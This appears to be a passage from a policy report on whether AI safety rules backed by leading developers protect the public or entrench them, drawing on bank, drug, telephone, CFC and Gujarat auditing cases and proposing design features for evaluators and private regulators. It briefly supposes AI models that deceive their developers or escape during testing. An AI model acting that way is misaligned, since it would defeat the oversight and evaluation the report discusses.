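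Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time, but the embarrassment of doing so after a critical report gives METR some protection. That protection is strongest while the public is paying attention, and METR might still leave out criticism for fear of losing access. Published disagreements cannot show how often that happens. A legal right of access would help most with this problem.

METR's work on the November assessment added up to about half a year of one person's time, whereas the OCC alone had about 65 full-time examiners at JPMorgan. The comparison exaggerates the difference because JPMorgan was a far larger company and METR was answering only one question. Six permanent staff is an improvement, but it still seems too few to monitor a company where AI agents do much of the work, unless METR uses AI to do much of the monitoring.

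Karpf also doubts that evaluators can resist the pay at AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth of that to apply there eventually. But if evaluators earned similar salaries, Karpf thinks the money would have to come from Anthropic's investors.

METR has a fairly good answer to the second half of this dilemma. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough to pay 50 people $400,000 a year each for three and a half years. It accepts free access and tokens from AI companies, which makes it somewhat dependent on them, but less than taking salaries would. The bank research also gives some reason to doubt that people become lenient to win a better job. However, Lucca and colleagues studied ordinary bank jobs, and early employees of a successful AI company can make fortunes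 that few bank examiners could have expected.

The last objection, that AI safety is a very small field, is harder to answer. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's leaders, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. An old grant to METR's parent organisation is weak evidence about METR today, but it illustrates how closely connected the people in the field are.

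People who share a community often share its assumptions, but these don't necessarily make them lenient. Someone who worries a lot about AI may be quick to find danger, which would suit a company campaigning for a slower pace. Mowshowitz notes, however, that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they don't seem to have just confirmed what they already believed. The simplest check would be for a second group with different friends and assumptions to examine the same evidence, but the redactions currently prevent this.

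It is too early to see any effect on accidents or market entry. Anthropic and OpenAI get the evaluations free and give up little beyond staff time and computing, though they also risk leaks. Nothing yet requires smaller developers to arrange similar evaluations. If a law did, they would have to compete for a small number of qualified evaluators, several of which already work with the two leading companies.

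## How to tell a safety gain from entrenchment

Most of the eight cases in the table mix protection for the public with protection for leading firms. The strength of the evidence varies a lot, and the three AI cases have hardly any results yet.

| Case | Who supported it | Main cost | Safety | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine licensing, 1902 | Largest makers, federal scientists, doctors | Clean premises and testing, hardest on small plants | Cleaner vaccine, partly from better bacteriology | Several producers closed, but new ones entered | Fair on motive, weak on the law's own effect |
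| Drug approval, 1962 and 1992 | Industry resisted proof of efficacy, then lobbied for fees with deadlines | Trials and fees | Useless drugs withdrawn, but deadlines probably did some harm | Small firms lost most from the 1962 law | Fairly strong on entry, disputed on safety |
| Bank capital, 1988 and 2004 | Large banks | More capital, and models that small banks could not afford | Banks' models understated risk | Large banks grew faster, effect on new banks unclear | Strong on the models, weak on entry |
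| AT&T's control of telephone equipment | AT&T and other telephone companies | Charges for customers, lost sales for rivals | Real hazards, which certification could also control | Closed until certification | Strong on entry, indirect on safety |
| Bans on CFCs and older pesticides | DuPont, makers of newer pesticides | Dearer substitutes | Ozone recovering, pesticide gain unclear | Few makers of CFC substitutes, generic pesticides shut out | Strong for CFCs, mixed for pesticides |
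| AI disclosure laws, 2025–26 | Anthropic, later OpenAI | Small for the firms covered | Unknown | Probably little effect | Forecasts only |
| AI testing and pacing proposals, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Tests, delay, perhaps higher prices | Unknown | Risk to open-weight developers and firms just behind the leaders | Proposals only |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Staff time, computing, risk of leaks | Unknown | None so far | A few early findings |

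All the older cases involved a real danger, except perhaps some pesticides. Much of the cost of regulation was fixed, so it burdened small firms most. The firms that supported regulation also wanted to limit it. Drug makers opposed a stronger vaccine law in 1914, AT&T fought parts of the 1934 communications law, and Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its published framework.

The cases differ most in whether customers could avoid the supporting firm's products and in who measured the danger. CFC users found substitutes that DuPont did not sell, while telephone customers had to rent AT&T's connecting device. Public scientists measured ozone, but banks estimated their own risks. Support for regulation and profit from it didn't always go together, since the largest drug companies seem to have gained from a law their industry fought.

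### Why motive is a weak test

Knowing why a leading firm asks for regulation does little to distinguish a safety gain from entrenchment, though people usually want to know the motive. Carpenter (2013) points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that when policy matches an industry's wishes, the public's interest and the industry's may coincide.

*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows that a rule can benefit the public even if its supporter wants only to hurt a rival. In the model, two firms make the same product with a dirty technology. A clean technology would remove the harm, but it costs more, especially for the weaker firm. Both firms know whether the clean technology is fairly cheap or expensive. The government doesn't know, and it thinks the technology is too unlikely to be cheap to justify requiring it. In the first period, the stronger firm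 can adopt the clean technology voluntarily. The government sees whether it does, then decides whether to require the technology in the second period.

Suppose that the price is $120 minus the number of units sold, and that each dirty unit does $25 of harm. The clean technology adds either $6 or $18 to the leader's cost per unit, and $30 more than that to the rival's. These invented numbers give the following results for one period:

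| | Clean technology cheap | Clean technology expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit with no rule | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Leader's profit if it alone goes clean | $1,296 | $784 |
| Leader's profit if a rule binds both firms | $2,304 | $1,936 |
| Rival's profit under the rule (was $1,600) | $324 | $196 |
| Rule's effect on society | $406 better off | $586 worse off |

The leader profits from the rule whether the technology is cheap or expensive, so the government can't learn from its public support which is true. Denicolò calls such statements "cheap talk". Going clean early is better evidence because it costs the leader $304 if the technology is cheap and $816 if it is expensive, while the rule would later bring in an extra $704 or $336. If the two periods are equally long, early adoption pays only when the technology is cheap, which is also when the rule is good for society. The public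 then gains even though the leader's motive is to take its rival's customers.

The signal becomes unreliable if the leader expects the rule to last a long time. In this example, once the second period counts more than about 2.4 times as much as the first, bluffing can be profitable even when the technology is expensive. In the equilibrium that Denicolò finds most reasonable, the leader then bluffs just often enough that, on average, the rule leaves society no better off than having no rule.

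In another version of the model, the rule keeps out the only potential competitor. The government may still be right to adopt it if the pollution is bad enough, so even complete entrenchment does not prove that a rule is harmful overall.

Denicolò's best real-world example is Arco, the largest firm affected by California's 1992 gasoline rules. The industry association opposed the rules, but Arco had already developed a cleaner gasoline and asked the state to base its standard on that fuel. The industry became more concentrated afterwards. DuPont, Denicolò's other example, fits less well. It had few substitutes ready when it first supported limits on CFCs in 1986, so its support was closer to cheap talk.

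The model assumes that the government wants what is best for society and knows how much harm the dirty product does. With AI, the size of the harm is a main point of dispute. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before using a new model for research is good evidence that the company can sustain a delay of that length. It does not show that smaller developers could do the same, that anyone could sustain a 90-day wait, or that waiting prevents accidents.

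A rule's origins are also a poor guide. Dickinson, who generally opposes technology-specific laws, describes how industry lobbyists softened California's 2018 privacy law, whose costs large firms could absorb most easily. Dickinson still accepts that the law "did meaningfully expand user rights".

### How much proof to demand

Carpenter and Moss want proof that an industry meant to shift policy in its own favor and that the public was harmed as a result. One of their examples of weaker reasoning comes from the economist Kip Viscusi. He noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to American workplace limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and inferred that they valued the limits as a barrier to entry. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might have lasted because of political inertia or public support.

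Moss and Carpenter describe a more famous mistake in the same book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Many scholars thought the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting in 1927 in order to protect existing stations. But every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision, and a study of the episode found essentially no evidence of capture.

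They also set out when capture is bad enough to justify abolishing a rule:

benefits − ordinary costs − losses due to capture < the minimum net benefit that makes a rule worth having

In the earlier invented example of safety tests that work, the tests cost $10 million a year and produced $150 million in benefits. If the minimum is zero, capture would have to cost the public more than $140 million a year before abolishing the rule was better than keeping it. Evidence of a smaller loss is a reason to repair the rule.

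Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, worries more about missing capture than about wrongly finding it. Metcalf describes capture as powerful organisations using regulation to "unjustly enrich themselves" and argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for it. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that, in Dickinson's summary of the argument, make AI vulnerable to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

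The two positions are compatible, because Metcalf estimates how likely capture is and Carpenter and Moss describe what would prove it in a particular case. Metcalf's caution is useful to legislators considering a bill, since they cannot wait for evidence of its harm. A critic who says an existing law was captured should meet a standard closer to Carpenter and Moss's.

But we cannot predict from Metcalf's reasons how companies will distort AI rules. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to weaken a rule as easily as to burden competitors. Moss and Carpenter think pressure to weaken rules is now probably more common, and the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried mainly about missing, weak or skewed rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that deregulating AI also "serves powerful interests". Firms that oppose regulation therefore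 deserve as much suspicion as firms that request it.

Dependence on industry knowledge can also make an honest regulator look captured. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty showing that regulators of a complex industry may favour it because they need its information, and that such regulation can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. But requiring proof of intent will miss some of what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators sincerely adopt the industry's worldview. This is a real risk in AI safety because the field is so small.

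### Who documented the danger, and who measures it

One useful test is whether people with no stake in the rule have documented the danger. The CFC ban did well on this test by 1988 because public scientists had measured the damage themselves, but many pesticide bans do badly because pesticide manufacturers supply much of the evidence.

Independent evidence of a danger does not justify every remedy. The telephone hazards were real, but AT&T's ban also covered the harmless Hush-A-Phone. The test can also reject a good rule too early. In the early 1980s, when forecasts of ozone loss were lower, it would have favored dropping controls that turned out to be necessary. With AI, the developer of the most capable model may be the first to see a new danger, and outsiders may not be able to confirm it until much later.

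It also matters who controls the measurements once a rule is in force. German banks underestimated default risks when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold. Telephone makers, in contrast, had to meet published limits, and anyone with the right equipment could check whether they did.

Taken literally, this test would reject most drug approvals, because companies run the trials of their own drugs. But the FDA can examine their data and refuse approval, so it matters more whether someone independent can check the measurements and act on them. METR can check some of Anthropic's measurements but has no power to act on them, and readers can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Independent oversight also doesn't help much if the measure is poor, as perplexity may be for AI capability.

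### What the supporter gives up

A rule looks more trustworthy when it costs its supporters money. AT&T's equipment ban restricted everyone but the telephone companies, whereas several of the large American banks that had wanted the 1988 bank accord had to strengthen their own capital under it.

Whether a rule would be costly to its supporter is an unreliable test, because the leading firms in Denicolò's model and in Salop and Scheffman's can profit from rules that raise their own costs. The test also fails when the supporter already meets the proposed standard. Parke-Davis already had the staff and buildings it wanted the 1902 regulations to require, so strict rules would have cost it little, but vaccine buyers still needed clean vaccine.

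Supporters reveal more by how they respond when lawmakers exempt small firms or remove the supporters' own advantages. A firm that mainly wants to burden small competitors should then lose interest. AT&T kept resisting certification, which would have protected the network without AT&T's connecting device. DuPont did better, because it encouraged a faster phase-out even after Congress had acted against its profits and some of its substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit even though it exempts smaller developers.

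Even this evidence can be misleading. The exempt developers may be too small to threaten OpenAI or Anthropic, in which case those firms lose nothing by supporting the exemption. A sincere supporter of regulation might also oppose an exemption because small organisations can do great harm, as did the St. Louis laboratory, which the 1902 law would apparently have exempted.

### Whether a milder remedy would work

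If a less strict rule would prevent as many accidents and let in more competitors, safety doesn't explain why a supporter prefers the stricter one. This was the best test in the AT&T case, because the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1970 that enforced certification could protect the network. With CFCs, however, neither labelling nor certification would have made it safe to keep releasing them.

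The test depends on knowing the alternatives. In 1969 nobody had shown that certification would work for telephones, so AT&T's connecting device might have passed the test. The cheaper rule can also look equally safe but prove harder to enforce.

For AI, possible alternatives include larger penalties for accidents and subsidies for safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and the firms that adapt it. A legal minimum safety standard for the final products does not necessarily reduce investment in safety, but one that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market. Penalties and subsidies can also increase investment. A subsidy would be easier on small firms than a requirement they must fund themselves. Penalties do little to deter a company that could not pay for the damage it caused.

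### Whether accidents fall

The most direct evidence of a safety gain is a fall in the number of people hurt, preferably measured by someone other than the rule's supporters. The fall in ozone-depleting chemicals is strong evidence of this kind. Vaccine contamination also fell after 1902, but producers had already begun using glycerin, so the law explains only part of the decline. A rule can also look worse than it is because regulators have started looking harder for problems.

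For AI, the larger problem is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose, as in the example of safety tests, that the chance of one is 2 percent a year without a law and 0.5 percent with a law that works. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82 percent if the law does nothing and 95 percent if it works. A person who was initially 50 percent confident that the law works should be only 54 percent confident after ten such years. It would take about 194 years without a catastrophe to become 95 percent confident.

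One catastrophe would be more informative, and if it happened in the first year, the same person's confidence should fall from 50 to 20 percent. But waiting for catastrophes is a bad way to evaluate a safety law. Kolt (2024) argues that markets are unlikely to prevent such events, because AI developers do not bear the costs of harm spread across society. A lack of data is therefore no reason to assume the industry will be safe without regulation.

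Near misses could provide evidence much sooner. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, a law that worked would reduce near misses from two a year to one every two years. Over five years, the chance of counting five or fewer near misses would be 96 percent if the law worked and 7 percent if it didn't. These figures assume that near misses and catastrophes have the same causes, and that companies report near misses equally often with and without the law. The second assumption is doubtful because a reporting law should increase reports.

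The counts also depend on what companies must report. California's law leaves out many near misses, including most thefts of model weights. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that official EU guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but does not bind companies or courts.

Comparing places with and without a law won't solve the problem either. Researchers could compare American drug companies with British ones, but a leading AI developer sells much the same models everywhere. If California's law makes a model safer, people in Texas benefit too.

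### A disclosure law with a high coverage threshold

By the tests, a disclosure law like California's shows little sign of entrenchment. It places only light duties on smaller developers, OpenAI and Anthropic have supported a similar law that treats smaller developers the same way, and any milder rule would be close to voluntary disclosure.

The safety gain is less certain, because the leading companies had already published frameworks and still set their own thresholds. Such a law therefore looks harmless to competition and modestly useful.

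That verdict on competition should change if computing becomes so cheap that many small companies qualify as frontier developers and spend a significant share of their budgets on compliance. It should also change if regulators start treating one leader's framework as the required model for everyone. Dickinson warns that dominant firms often present their internal practices as "best practices," which competitors with different designs will struggle to follow.

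Evidence that the law led developers to fix dangerous faults would strengthen the case for it, while vaguer promises from developers would weaken that case. The law would also look much worse if it replaced stronger protections.

### An antitrust exemption for slowing development

An antitrust exemption that lets leading developers agree to slow down does much worse. It would not require anyone to make a model safer. The companies would move somewhat more slowly but save money, and their customers would wait longer for better models. The narrower exemption for sharing safety information is one milder alternative.

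Another weakness is that, unless outsiders can inspect every participant, the companies themselves would judge how dangerous their models are and whether they have slowed down enough. METR's evidence that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research is relevant, but much of it is secret, and it does not show that a catastrophe is near.

A broad exemption therefore looks more like a cartel with a plausible safety purpose than like a proven safety measure. The narrower exemption does much better on these tests.

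Stronger independent evidence of a danger that would arrive before Congress could act might justify a broader exemption. The evidence would be more convincing if several groups with access to the leading laboratories identified the danger separately, and if at least some of them had no ties to the companies. A developer could also make its case more credible by slowing down before its rivals agreed to, though Denicolò's model suggests it might do so partly to win a profitable rule.

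Critics of an exemption would have a stronger case if, once it was in force, the companies' profit margins rose and they spent little of the extra time on testing. The exemption would look more like a real safety measure if the companies delayed profitable models to fix faults that outsiders could verify. Several years without a catastrophe should hardly change anyone's mind.

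## Design features that keep a welcomed rule honest

Legislators have to vote on a rule before anyone can tell whether it will prevent accidents or entrench the firms that asked for it, but they can write it so that its supporters' motives matter less. Most of the design features that help have drawbacks, and the evidence for them ranges from a randomised experiment to pure theory.

### Auditors that the company does not choose

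A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by a private firm.

Under Gujarat's existing system, plants hired their own auditors and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported, even though the state recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off any who filed false reports.

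The experiment covered 473 plants. For two years, about half of them followed new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000

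Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often only barely. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

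This is the strongest evidence for any of the design features, because a lottery decided which plants got the new rules. But those plants got all the rules together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think each would be weak alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business despite the repeat visits.

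AI evaluations are harder to check this way because two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, while two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. There are also few evaluators to assign. A regulator could start with questions that have clearer answers, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, and have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests.

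A levy on developers could pay for evaluations. Suppose five developers have yearly revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $4.5 billion and $0.5 billion, and evaluating each developer costs $20 million. Equal fees would take 4 percent of the smallest developer's revenue. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise the same $100 million but charge that developer only $500,000. The largest would pay $50 million and might expect influence in return, such as drug companies have over the FDA's goals. Legislators should therefore set the levy in law and not let the companies negotiate over the work it pays for.

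Evaluators may also go easy on a company they own shares in or hope to join. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests making evaluators sell their shares and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. The rule on shares seems clearly worthwhile, since an evaluator who owns shares can lose money by reporting a fault. Long bans on changing jobs are harder to justify. Research on bank examiners found little sign that they were lenient in order to win jobs, and such bans would discourage experts from becoming evaluators.

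### Sanctions behind the findings

Honest audits probably reduced pollution in Gujarat because plant owners feared the regulator, which could close their plants or cut off their electricity. The American chemical industry's trade association tried to improve its members' behaviour without sanctions. It launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.

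Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. But one of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes set no targets for emissions, members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using emissions data weighted by each chemical's toxicity. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as we would expect of companies with a reputation to protect. But members tended to pollute more than other companies of similar size in the same line of business, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members.

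The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the programme may have done no harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The industry's total emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the period. The programme could have contributed to this by drawing attention to companies outside it. Still, none of the analyses showed that joining made a company improve faster.

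A voluntary AI safety code could fail in the same way, by making careless developers look like careful ones. Self-regulation is more likely to work when the government backs it. The nuclear power industry's own safety institute twice passed its findings about a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another, which is another reason to leave sanctions to the government.

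Fines have to be large enough to deter violations. The state AI laws cap them at $3 million per violation. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $2 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Large fines may harm competition, though.

### Thresholds that spare small firms

The GDPR applies to companies of all sizes. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and measuring visits. They tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 websites used through 2018, with enforcement beginning on 25 May.

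| Change since before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | down 15% | back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | up 17% | back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | down 24% | down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | up 25% | up 6% |

Concentration rose because websites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most. The figures for the first week are more reliable than the later ones, because most of the fall happened within two days of the deadline and the later figures also reflect the market's general growth. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so the recovery may only mean that websites stopped worrying about fines. A law with real enforcement might have a more lasting effect.

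Websites with a few European visitors dropped more suppliers than those with many. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because the fines depend on worldwide revenue, so even a website with little European business could face a large fine.

Small suppliers lost customers, perhaps because a well-known supplier seemed legally safer, but the law did not force any of them out of the market. Small AI developers could lose customers the same way, even if an AI law exempts them, because a bank or hospital may prefer a model that has passed an official audit. Exempt developers should therefore be able to volunteer for an inexpensive official test.

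A high threshold may also protect against capture. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) mention regulating only an industry's dominant firm. If that firm captures its regulator and raises prices, its unregulated competitors can undercut it. This competition restrains prices, but it does nothing to stop an unregulated laboratory from releasing a dangerous model.

More small developers will probably be able to do so over time. Ball estimates that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to develop today will cost $1 million in two years, and developers far below the revenue thresholds will have it. Ball also notes that many thresholds based on computing power would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were among the most capable of their time.

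The government could pay for a short test of any model that might plausibly have a dangerous ability, and impose the full duties only if the model turned out to have it. Small developers of harmless models would then pay almost nothing. But the government would first need to find the models, which is hard when developers have no duty to register.

### Published standards that any firm can meet

A leading firm gains an advantage if officials treat its own practices as the rule, or if nobody outside the government knows what the rule is. A published standard prevents both. The best evidence comes from the telephone industry, where published limits let hundreds of manufacturers sell equipment without AT&T's permission.

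China has published a numerical standard for AI. Hadfield and Clark (2026) report in *Regulatory Markets* that developers must assemble at least 500 questions a model should refuse and at least 500 it should not. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and at most 5 percent of the second, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

Part of the test's purpose is political censorship, and its effect on quality and cost is unknown. But a new company can at least see what it has to achieve. The main weakness is that developers assemble the test questions themselves, which gives them some of the freedom that German banks had when they estimated their own risks. A regulator could publish the pass marks and sample questions but keep its own test questions secret.

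Who writes the standard also matters. Research cited by Hadfield and Clark found that industry groups supplied, on average, 60 to 65 percent of the responses to proposed American accounting standards. Small developers and independent researchers have less time to respond, so a government that wants to hear from them may have to pay them for their work.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments may not have enough experts to set and enforce good AI standards. Hadfield and Clark would therefore have private companies and nonprofits do much of the work. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate. It would work as follows:

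1. The government sets a goal, such as high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make biological weapons.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the goal.
3. Every developer must hire one of them but may switch to another.
4. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost rather than on leniency, because each keeps its licence only if it meets the government's goal. The government would also watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

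The capture risk is that developers will choose whichever regulator demands the least of them. Gujarat's old system also let firms choose among licensed auditors who could lose their licences, and more than a quarter of readings were still false passes. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger, citing the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded federal supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

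They also concede that an industry with only two or three developers could not support several competing regulators, and the most advanced AI models may well come from an industry that small. Because catastrophes are so rare, the government would have to judge a private regulator by its methods rather than its results, which takes the expertise that the government was short of in the first place.

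Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which developers certified by a licensed private body would be protected from injury and damage lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm that users did not cause, such as fraud by a model that escaped during testing.

To discourage developers from shopping for a lenient certifier, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations. But officials might never dare to use this power against a certifier that most of the leading developers had hired. The developers most exposed to lawsuits would also gain most from joining, just as Responsible Care attracted the dirtier companies.

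How governments pay private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two schemes. Under "bounty incentives", the government pays a regulator only when the regulator catches unsafe behaviour. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies observe this before deciding how safe to be.

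Suppose good methods cost a regulator $1 million per company, and catching an unsafe company earns it a $3 million bounty. If companies behave safely whenever their regulator uses good methods, that regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million. Regulators therefore don't invest in good methods, and companies stay unsafe. With a vigilant payment of $3 million instead, a regulator that uses good methods keeps $2 million, while a careless one gets nothing if the government discovers what it missed.

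In the invented example, the government also has to discover more than a third of the failures itself before good methods become more profitable than careless ones. If it discovers only a fifth, a careless regulator still earns more, averaging $2.4 million. The government could check less often if it paid regulators more, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can lead to excessive regulation where the risks are low.

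So far, only a model supports vigilant incentives, though the payments in Gujarat worked similarly, since auditors earned more for accuracy and nothing extra for finding violations. The remaining capture risk is political, because AI companies that could no longer influence their private regulators could still lobby the government to stop checking those regulators.

### Outsiders with information and a right to act

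Regulators and companies that deal with each other for years can solve problems without going to court, but the same familiarity makes capture easier. Rotating staff or limiting officials' discretion reduces that risk but makes cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead add a third party, a public-interest group with all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the company. The regulator could still cooperate with the company, but the two could not make a bad bargain in private.

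The group would not have to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s, an Australian consumer federation had the resources to join only about 50 committees of the national standards body at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the minutes. The federation believed the standards body would warn it about important matters, because the federation would probably find out anyway and could then make trouble.

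Private enforcement already exists in some areas. The US False Claims Act lets private citizens sue over fraud on the government's behalf. After Congress strengthened the act in the 1980s, citizens brought many cases, mainly against defence contractors.

Ayres and Braithwaite call their own case purely theoretical. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* criticizes them for not taking the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. The public-interest group could be captured too, a particular worry in AI safety, where AI companies and their staff fund some of the advocacy. Giving the role to several groups with different views and funders would help. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss giving every citizen a voucher to fund a group of their choice.

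Full access would also be dangerous if it let someone leak model weights or instructions for a weapon. Instead, a few people with security clearance could see the evidence and bring a case before a judge, who would examine the evidence in private.

Evaluators also need a right to publish, since a company could otherwise hide a bad result. METR has this right at Anthropic, but the company decides what to redact. A judge or an official with technical advisers could settle disputes over redactions. This would take time and probably expose some commercial secrets, but it would make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential.

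### Liability, state laws and expiry dates

If passing an official test protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has little reason to fix problems that the test misses. Keeping the developer liable preserves that reason but also creates uncertainty. Ball reports that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in American injury litigation, and that in the 1980s fear of lawsuits left makers of vaccines and aircraft struggling to get insurance. Ball also argues that nobody can sue a telephone company because a customer used the telephone for fraud.

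The comparison with telephones is imperfect, because an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. As a possible compromise, Ball suggests ending the safe harbour for incidents that cause more than $500 million in damage. Developers would then remain liable for the billion-dollar catastrophes that the state AI laws cover. Above the $500 million threshold, certification could still count as evidence of reasonable care without deciding the case.

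A federal floor, which states may exceed, guards against companies accepting a weak national law to get rid of stronger state ones. But developers may then face several sets of rules, which small companies find hardest to manage. States could reduce the burden by accepting the same reports and audits. There is little direct evidence on how well a federal floor would work for AI, though Olney's advice to the railroads illustrates the danger.

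Expiry dates make legislators reconsider rules that may have outlived their purpose, but they also give companies leverage when the public depends on what expires, as it does on the FDA's user fees. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to provisions companies want to keep, such as a safe harbour or an antitrust exemption. Funding for evaluators and duties to report incidents should continue until Congress repeals them, with regular reviews of the thresholds.

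### Supervised talks in place of a broad antitrust exemption

AI companies could share safety information without a broad antitrust exemption that might protect a cartel. Ball suggests that the government or a private governance body could act as an intermediary.

Congress could also authorise direct talks with these conditions:

- an official sets the agenda and attends every meeting
- the companies may discuss hazards, tests and safeguards, but not prices, customers or release dates
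- antitrust officials receive a full record, and the public gets a summary
- small and open-weight developers may take part
- the permission expires after a year or two unless Congress renews it

If the talks revealed a danger that justified slowing down, the government would decide on the delay and apply it to everyone. An official process could take weeks, while a dangerous model could spread within hours, so companies should be free to send urgent warnings immediately and report them to the officials afterwards. The officials could also become too sympathetic to the companies, which is one reason to keep a full record.

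### How current laws and proposals compare

The table rates the state disclosure laws, Anthropic's legislative proposals of 2026, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Feature | State disclosure laws | Anthropic's proposals | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice and payment of evaluators | Weak: only Illinois requires an audit | Good in June (random assignment suggested), weak in October (evaluators certify themselves) | Mixed: some take no payment, but companies choose them |
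| Serious sanctions | Weak: fines of up to $3 million | Good in June (power to block models), weak in October (only for imminent harm) | None |
| Light burden on small developers | Good: few duties below $500 million in revenue | Good in June: high financial thresholds | Good: voluntary |
| Coverage of dangerous small developers | Weak | Mixed in June: covers big spenders without revenue, but not cheap models | Weak |
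| Published common standard | Weak: developers set their own limits | Mixed in June, weak in October | Weak |
| Right to publish | Mixed: developers publish, with redactions | Good in June: evaluators may publish disagreements | Mixed: companies control redactions |
| Liability | Not their main subject | Good in June: no safe harbour | Unaffected |
| Room for stronger state laws | Does not apply | Good in June, weak in October | Does not apply |

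Anthropic's June framework has the best design, but it is only a proposal, and the October draft dropped several of its strongest features. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would be better than evaluators who certify themselves. The easiest improvement to the state laws would be for Illinois to assign auditors at random before its audits begin in 2028.

No law could have all these features at full strength, because some of them conflict. Hadfield and Clark rely on developers' freedom to choose a regulator, which the Gujarat experiment removed. The Gujarat evidence is stronger, so private evaluators should compete for a place in the pool and a lottery should match them with developers. But a lottery needs a reasonably large pool, and strict rules about evaluators' past employment would shrink it.

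Large fines make it harder to learn from near misses because they give companies a reason not to report them. A law can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than incidents that companies report promptly. Fines based on revenue may also drive customers towards the largest suppliers, as the GDPR seems to have done, unless small developers have an affordable way to show that their models are safe.

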